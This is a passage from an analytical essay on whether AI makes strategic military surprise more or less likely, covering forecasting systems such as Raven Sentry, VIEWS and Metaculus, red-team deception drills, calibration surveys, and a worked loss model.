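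Structured challenge is meant to find errors before they happen. The CIA training aid recommends premortems, in which analysts assume that their current view is wrong and work out how that could have happened. For a warning tool, the exercise might start from the premise that it is next March, the neighbour has invaded, and the software raised no alert. A logistics officer taking part could well have mentioned freight covers. The aid also advises analysts to pay attention to facts that don't fit, and notes that analysts may hold back a warning for fear of being wrong or annoying their superiors.

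The evidence that such methods work is thin. A CIA analyst developed the aid's advice from more than two dozen cases of surprise between 1939 and 2010. Studying only surprises can reveal what went wrong, but it can't show whether premortems would have prevented them, or how often agencies avoided surprise without premortems. Betts is sceptical of devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view) and of most other popular remedies. He thinks that leaders lack the time for some, and that others solve old problems but create new ones. For example, giving every side an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and leaders who aren't experts find it hard to judge between experts who disagree. A minister would have much the same difficulty judging between two language models that contradict each other.

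AI could make it easier to challenge analysts' conclusions. The Cipher Brief argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses at a scale that used to take far too much labour, but it also warns that analytic methods can end up being used just for show. That would be very easy with a machine that produces five alternatives for every report. If the same model wrote both the report and the alternatives, they might also all share its blind spots.

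### Teams that deceive their own side

An agency can create some of the feedback it lacks by paying people to fool it. Besides occasional drills of the whole pipeline, a small team could move real vehicles under covers, plant false ship tracks or publish misleading pages. If a real deception comes once in ten years and the team stages one a month, the agency gets 120 staged cases to learn from for each real one.

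Swarm Forge, one of the seven leading projects in the Pentagon's strategy, could house this work. It pairs elite military units with technologists to find new ways of fighting "with and against" AI. A deception team does its job best when it exposes flaws in a system that another official must report on every month, so it should not work for that official. As with any red team, failing to fool the system would be weaker evidence than fooling it.

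Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2016 Britain held two pandemic exercises, Alice and Cygnus. As Ikani recounts, the final reports identified clear gaps, and one lesson of Cygnus was that government bodies needed to share information better. They were still sharing it badly when COVID-19 arrived four years later. A parliamentary inquiry found that short-term demands had repeatedly displaced long-term preparation.

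An agency could guard against this by assigning each flaw to an official, who must fix it by a set date or sign a statement accepting the risk. That would at least make inaction visible while the official was still in the job. Hegseth's project leaders already report to his deputy every month on how fast they are moving, and they could use the same report to list the deceptions their tools missed.

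## Whether AI makes strategic surprise more or less likely

An agency that pays a team to fool its own software will learn where the software fails, but not whether the agency would be better off without it. A classifier that misses covered tanks may still find more launchers than the few analysts who would otherwise search the images. Writers on AI and surprise disagree about whether AI makes surprise more or less likely, partly because some ask whether AI can end surprise and others ask whether it gives governments more warning on average.

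### Longer warning and its limits

The optimistic case is that AI makes strategic surprise less likely because software can watch more places than people can and sort what it finds sooner, which leaves a government more time to respond. Balakrishnan and colleagues are cautious about prediction, but they see promise in using AI to track the conditions that make conflict likely. They also see promise in using it to work out the possible consequences of a shock immediately after it happens, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect. This second use wouldn't prevent a surprise, but it could help a government recover from a fundamental one.

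OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious in *AI and International Security*. They expect AI to sharpen "situational awareness", by which they mean a state's ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events. They conclude from the past decade of research that deep learning, given enough computing power and data, will solve any problem where success can be measured. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has an interest in the claim. Strategic warning also fits this conclusion poorly, because wars are rare and it is hard to tell whether a warning was right.

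Joel Brenner, a former counterintelligence official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but won't eliminate strategic surprise. He points out that closed countries such as North Korea yield little data, and that classification rules prevent agencies from combining some of the data they do collect. He also thinks AI cannot change a closed mind, such as that of Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal.

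Brenner's deeper reason is that political forecasts can change what they predict. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, as he puts it, but governments respond to one another's moves. If a forecast leads one state to reinforce its border, the other may delay its attack or choose another route. He grants that a few more hours or days of warning would be valuable. His argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether surprise will become rarer, since AI could halve the number of surprises without ending them.

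Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) make an economic argument in *Prediction and Judgment*. When a technology makes one thing cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. AI makes statistical prediction cheaper, so it raises the value of good data and of judgement, meaning decisions about which goals and risks matter. Armies will make more predictions, but Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect on their decisions "indeterminate". They also expect rivals to attack the data and the judgement. The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021 fit the forecast of attacks on data, although nobody knows who made them.

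By the same logic, human spies should become more valuable. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer who recruited and ran agents, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that as AI spreads cheap sensors and fabricated material, agencies will depend more on sources whose reliability they have tested over years. But he warns that an agent can now use a language model to invent plausible reports and supporting photographs, which used to require an intelligence service's help. Cameras and pattern recognition also make it riskier for officers to meet agents. Human sources could therefore become both more valuable and harder to obtain, so an agency can't assume they will make up for unreliable sensors.

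### Hiders and finders

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI may help those who hide more than those who search. His 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* challenges the idea that computers can lift the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders act. It mainly examines whether AI could let one nuclear power find and destroy all of another's missiles before they could be fired.

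*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains one of Geist's reasons for doubting this. Some data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to discount. More data can't supply that theory, because some of the new data may be false too.

The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. If satellites find 40 shapes in a forest, and each may be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Ten more shapes multiply that number by about a thousand. Another sensor can rule out many combinations, but it also produces more data to reconcile with the rest.

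As Lin points out, the mathematical result applies to the worst case, and the problem may be much easier on ordinary battlefields. An approximate answer would also often be enough for strategic warning, because an official can see that something has changed in the forest without knowing which of the 40 shapes are decoys. An attacker trying to destroy every launcher would need to know which shapes are real. The complexity argument therefore applies more strongly to a disarming strike than to early warning.

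Geist also argues that hiders adapt, which applies to both. A state knows its own forces better than its rival does, and can rehearse countermeasures on them. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped chaff (material that creates false echoes) and flew lower. In *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed that AI could automate such efforts through "fog of war machines", which would plan deceptions using decoys, fake signals and real equipment. An army could even add artificial-looking flaws to its genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy couldn't train a detector to recognize it.

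Events since 2019 support part of this. Spoofing has become much more common, but satellite images contradicted every false warship track that an investigator could check, and no public evidence shows an automated deception planner in use. Hiders may also need years to adapt. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, sensors could be decades ahead of what its designers expected. Geist's argument assumes that hiders can adapt quickly, as an air force can by laying tyres on a bomber in a day, but a navy would need more than ten years to redesign its submarines.

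More fog of war could prevent the worst kind of surprise, a nuclear first strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's view that this fog may allow nuclear deterrence to hold, since an attacker could never be sure of finding every missile. The same uncertainty might make a conventional attack easier to conceal. Geist and Blumenthal expected a "more jittery world", in which states stay on alert because they can't tell what their rivals are hiding.

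### Raven Sentry

The best-known military forecasting system is Raven Sentry, which American forces used to predict insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Its reported accuracy was about 70%.

The task suited a machine because insurgents attacked often, which gave the system many examples to learn from, and its users soon found out whether a forecast was right. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that models predicting where events will happen usually forecast a week or less ahead and cover small areas of particular interest. A system trying to predict a surprise invasion after decades of peace would lack both the examples and the feedback.

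The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts, each for one district in one week, and insurgents attack in 100 of those district-weeks. Three hypothetical systems could produce very different results.

| System | Warnings | Attacks warned of | Attacks missed | Warnings that were right | All forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
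| Cautious | 50 | 35 | 65 | 70% | 92% |
| Eager | 400 | 70 | 30 | 18% | 64% |
| Always "no attack" | 0 | 0 | 100 | none issued | 90% |

A system that rarely warns of attacks and one that often does could both score "70%" on different measures, if 70% of the first system's warnings are correct and the second predicts 70% of attacks. A system that never issues a warning would still be right in most of its forecasts, because usually no attack occurs. A fair test would also compare these systems with an officer who simply marks last month's trouble spots, since attacks tend to recur in the same places.

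Even excellent forecasts of individual attacks would not have provided strategic warning. The speed of Kabul's fall in 2021 surprised Washington. It depended largely on whether Afghan soldiers would keep fighting, a different question from where insurgents would strike next.

### Predicting wars in public

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, an early-warning project that lets outsiders examine forecasts of armed conflict much more closely. It has held two competitions.

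In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of people killed. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that complex machine-learning models were the best individual tools. But even these tended to miss outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places. On common measures of accuracy, most entries did worse than a model that always predicted no change.

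This happened partly because most places are peaceful most of the time, so a model can score well by predicting almost no violence anywhere. In the project's data, 87% of the monthly figures for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for grid squares about 55 kilometres across near the equator.

For the second competition, the organisers asked for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths might mean that one or two deaths are nearly certain, or that there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120, and only the latter should worry a minister. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, and they had to make their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the events.

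Partway through the contest, in February 2025, PRIO reported that the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of every entry for both countries and grid squares. Elaborate methods had not yet shown a clear advantage, though the interim ranking could easily change and one year contains few new wars.

A forecast can depend on the recent past. In *The geometry of conflict* (2026), for example, the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023 looks much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths each in 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many. A competing model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such squares. The example was chosen to compare the two models, so it doesn't establish how often either is wrong, and these counts don't show whether either model identified the right squares.

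These forecasts can help an aid agency that needs to know where fighting will probably continue. They are a less direct test of what an intelligence service could do, because the service would also have secret reports and satellite images of troops. But a rival would try to falsify that extra material, whereas nobody had an obvious reason to deceive the entrants in an academic competition.

### Forecasting tournaments

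General-purpose language models now compete in forecasting tournaments, where entrants give probabilities for a wide range of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The forecasting site Metaculus has run such tournaments between AI programs and professional forecasters. *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson, johnbash and Metaculus, 2025) found that the professionals still had a clear lead in the second quarter of 2025.

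In February 2026, however, Pruet and colleagues wrote that within the past year AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. The two claims may be compatible, because experts in a subject are not necessarily skilled forecasters. A bot could match them and still lose to people whom Metaculus had picked for their forecasting. The models behind the 2025 bots are also well out of date by October 2026, so the professionals' lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

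Even a bot that beat every professional in a forecasting tournament would have shown only part of what strategic warning requires. A tournament question such as "Will Egypt attack Israel by 31 October?" supplies the hypothesis, which an analyst would have to think of. Tournaments are therefore a fairly good test of whether AI could prevent situational surprises, but a poor test of whether it could prevent fundamental ones.

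An agency could partly solve this by having a model write the questions too. The model might describe 10,000 possible attacks and estimate the probability of each every week, which no human staff could do. If 1% of these estimates crossed the alarm threshold by mistake, analysts would receive 100 false alarms a week. That might be manageable, and some of the questions might cover attacks that nobody at the agency had considered. But a rival could still plant evidence to keep the estimate for the attack it was planning low, and tournaments on public questions don't normally test for this.

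### Whether anything has changed since April 2025

In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They describe two main obstacles, the shortage of data and the unpredictability of individuals. A leader may act on impulse, or someone whom no agency was watching may start a crisis, like the fruit seller whose self-immolation triggered the Arab Spring. They compare the task to predicting forest fires, where software may be able to track the dry wood and predict a fire's path but not when somebody will strike a match.

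They also describe a trade-off between how far ahead a model looks and how specific it is.

| What the model predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| A country's general risk of instability | Years |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Months |
| Where events will happen | Days to weeks |

Long-range forecasts can be accurate but useless. Most ministers, for example, would learn nothing new from a model that predicts stability in Denmark and instability in Niger. Short-range forecasts are more useful, but they may leave too little time to call up reserves.

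Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that Rhombus Power, a private company, reportedly used AI to make accurate predictions of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. This seems to be evidence that AI makes strategic surprise less likely, but American intelligence agencies also predicted the invasion, so the case doesn't show that AI warned of something people would have missed. One correct forecast also doesn't show how many false alarms the same system would raise elsewhere.

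No public evidence since April 2025 clearly overturns the finding. The VIEWS ranking and the Metaculus results are consistent with it, but both are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. OpenAI's claim of expert-level forecasting concerns world events in general, and experts themselves have a poor record of predicting flashpoints. A government with a reliable system would also have good reason to keep it secret, because rivals who knew about it would look for ways around it.

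This finding may not hold as AI improves. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite experts who thought that artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people at most tasks, could arrive within two or three years and expected it to improve warning considerably. Better reasoning would help with evidence that people have but misread, as Israeli intelligence did before the 1973 war, but it would help less when a leader has not yet decided what to do.

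### What people would have done

It would be unfair to fault AI for mistakes that people would also have made. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made over 63,000 judgements about military, political and economic matters. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The second result may trouble a warning officer more, because it means officials were often wrong about things they had nearly ruled out.

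Most of the questions concerned current facts, and the officials answered them quickly, so the survey measures intuition. Finished intelligence has a better, though mixed, record. The survey article summarises two studies. In one, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were generally underconfident. In the other, 199 judgements in American estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. A model that drafts formal estimates should therefore match the Canadian analysts, but the standard is lower for one that gives officials quick answers.

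The same comparison is possible for cases where AI has failed, or probably would have.

| Case | What people did, or probably would have done |
|---|---|
| Missile reports from Cuba, 1962 | Dismissed them, as a model trained on the files would have |
| Crop images from the wrong season | Asked for the dates, and probably made fewer errors |
| Bombers with tyres on their wings | Recognised them, as journalists did |
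| The Chinese ship's manifest, 2026 | Possibly made the same mistake, but perhaps with more argument first |
| A million intercepted items a day | Left nearly all of them unread |

People did better than software, or probably would have, when they looked at an odd image themselves. Software does better when there is far too much material for anyone to read. Neither has a clear advantage when a rival breaks with precedent. AI should therefore reduce surprise where it examines material that people would have ignored, but may increase it where it replaces a person who would have looked. The same classifier can do both within one agency, depending on where managers reassign the analysts it frees.

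In the survey, two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. An agency deciding whether to buy AI should therefore also ask what its staff could do after inexpensive training.

### Fewer surprises and larger losses

A government could suffer fewer surprises with AI and still lose more from them. Suppose that without AI, a country suffers ten small surprises a decade, each causing one unit of damage, and an average of 0.2 large ones (one every 50 years), each causing 100 units. AI cuts the small surprises to four a decade and the large ones to 0.15 (one every 67 years). Encouraged by this, the government reduces its reserves, so a large surprise now causes 200 units of damage. The expected damage per decade rises from 30 units to 34.

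| | Loss from small surprises | Loss from large surprises | Expected loss per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 30 |
| With AI, same reserves | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 | 19 |
| With AI, smaller reserves | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.15 × 200 = 30 | 34 |

The software improved warning of both kinds, but the government ended up worse off than before unless cutting its reserves saved enough money to cover the difference. Cutting the reserves was better than keeping them only if it saved more than 15 units a decade.

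Although the numbers are invented, Israel behaved this way before October 2023, when it stationed fewer troops on the Gaza border partly because it trusted its barrier and its warning system. Large surprises could also do more damage if one classifier monitors a whole border and makes the same mistake everywhere. Brenner expects competing AI systems within a government to produce conflicting assessments, and thinks surprise would become more likely if those assessments ever converged.

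Rivals would also choose their attacks differently. A state that knows its neighbour watches the border closely may give up on small raids and attack only when it believes it can evade the software. The remaining attacks would then be the ones the software was least likely to catch. If that raised the frequency of large surprises in the second row from 0.15 to 0.3 a decade, the expected loss would again be 34, even with full reserves.

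The government would struggle to tell which row it was in. If large surprises occur independently, the chance of a decade without one is 82% at the original rate and 86% at the lower rate. After ten years, the government would most likely have seen only a fall in small surprises, from ten to four, whether its expected loss had dropped to 19 or risen to 34. The finance ministry could cite that record as a reason to cut the reserves further.
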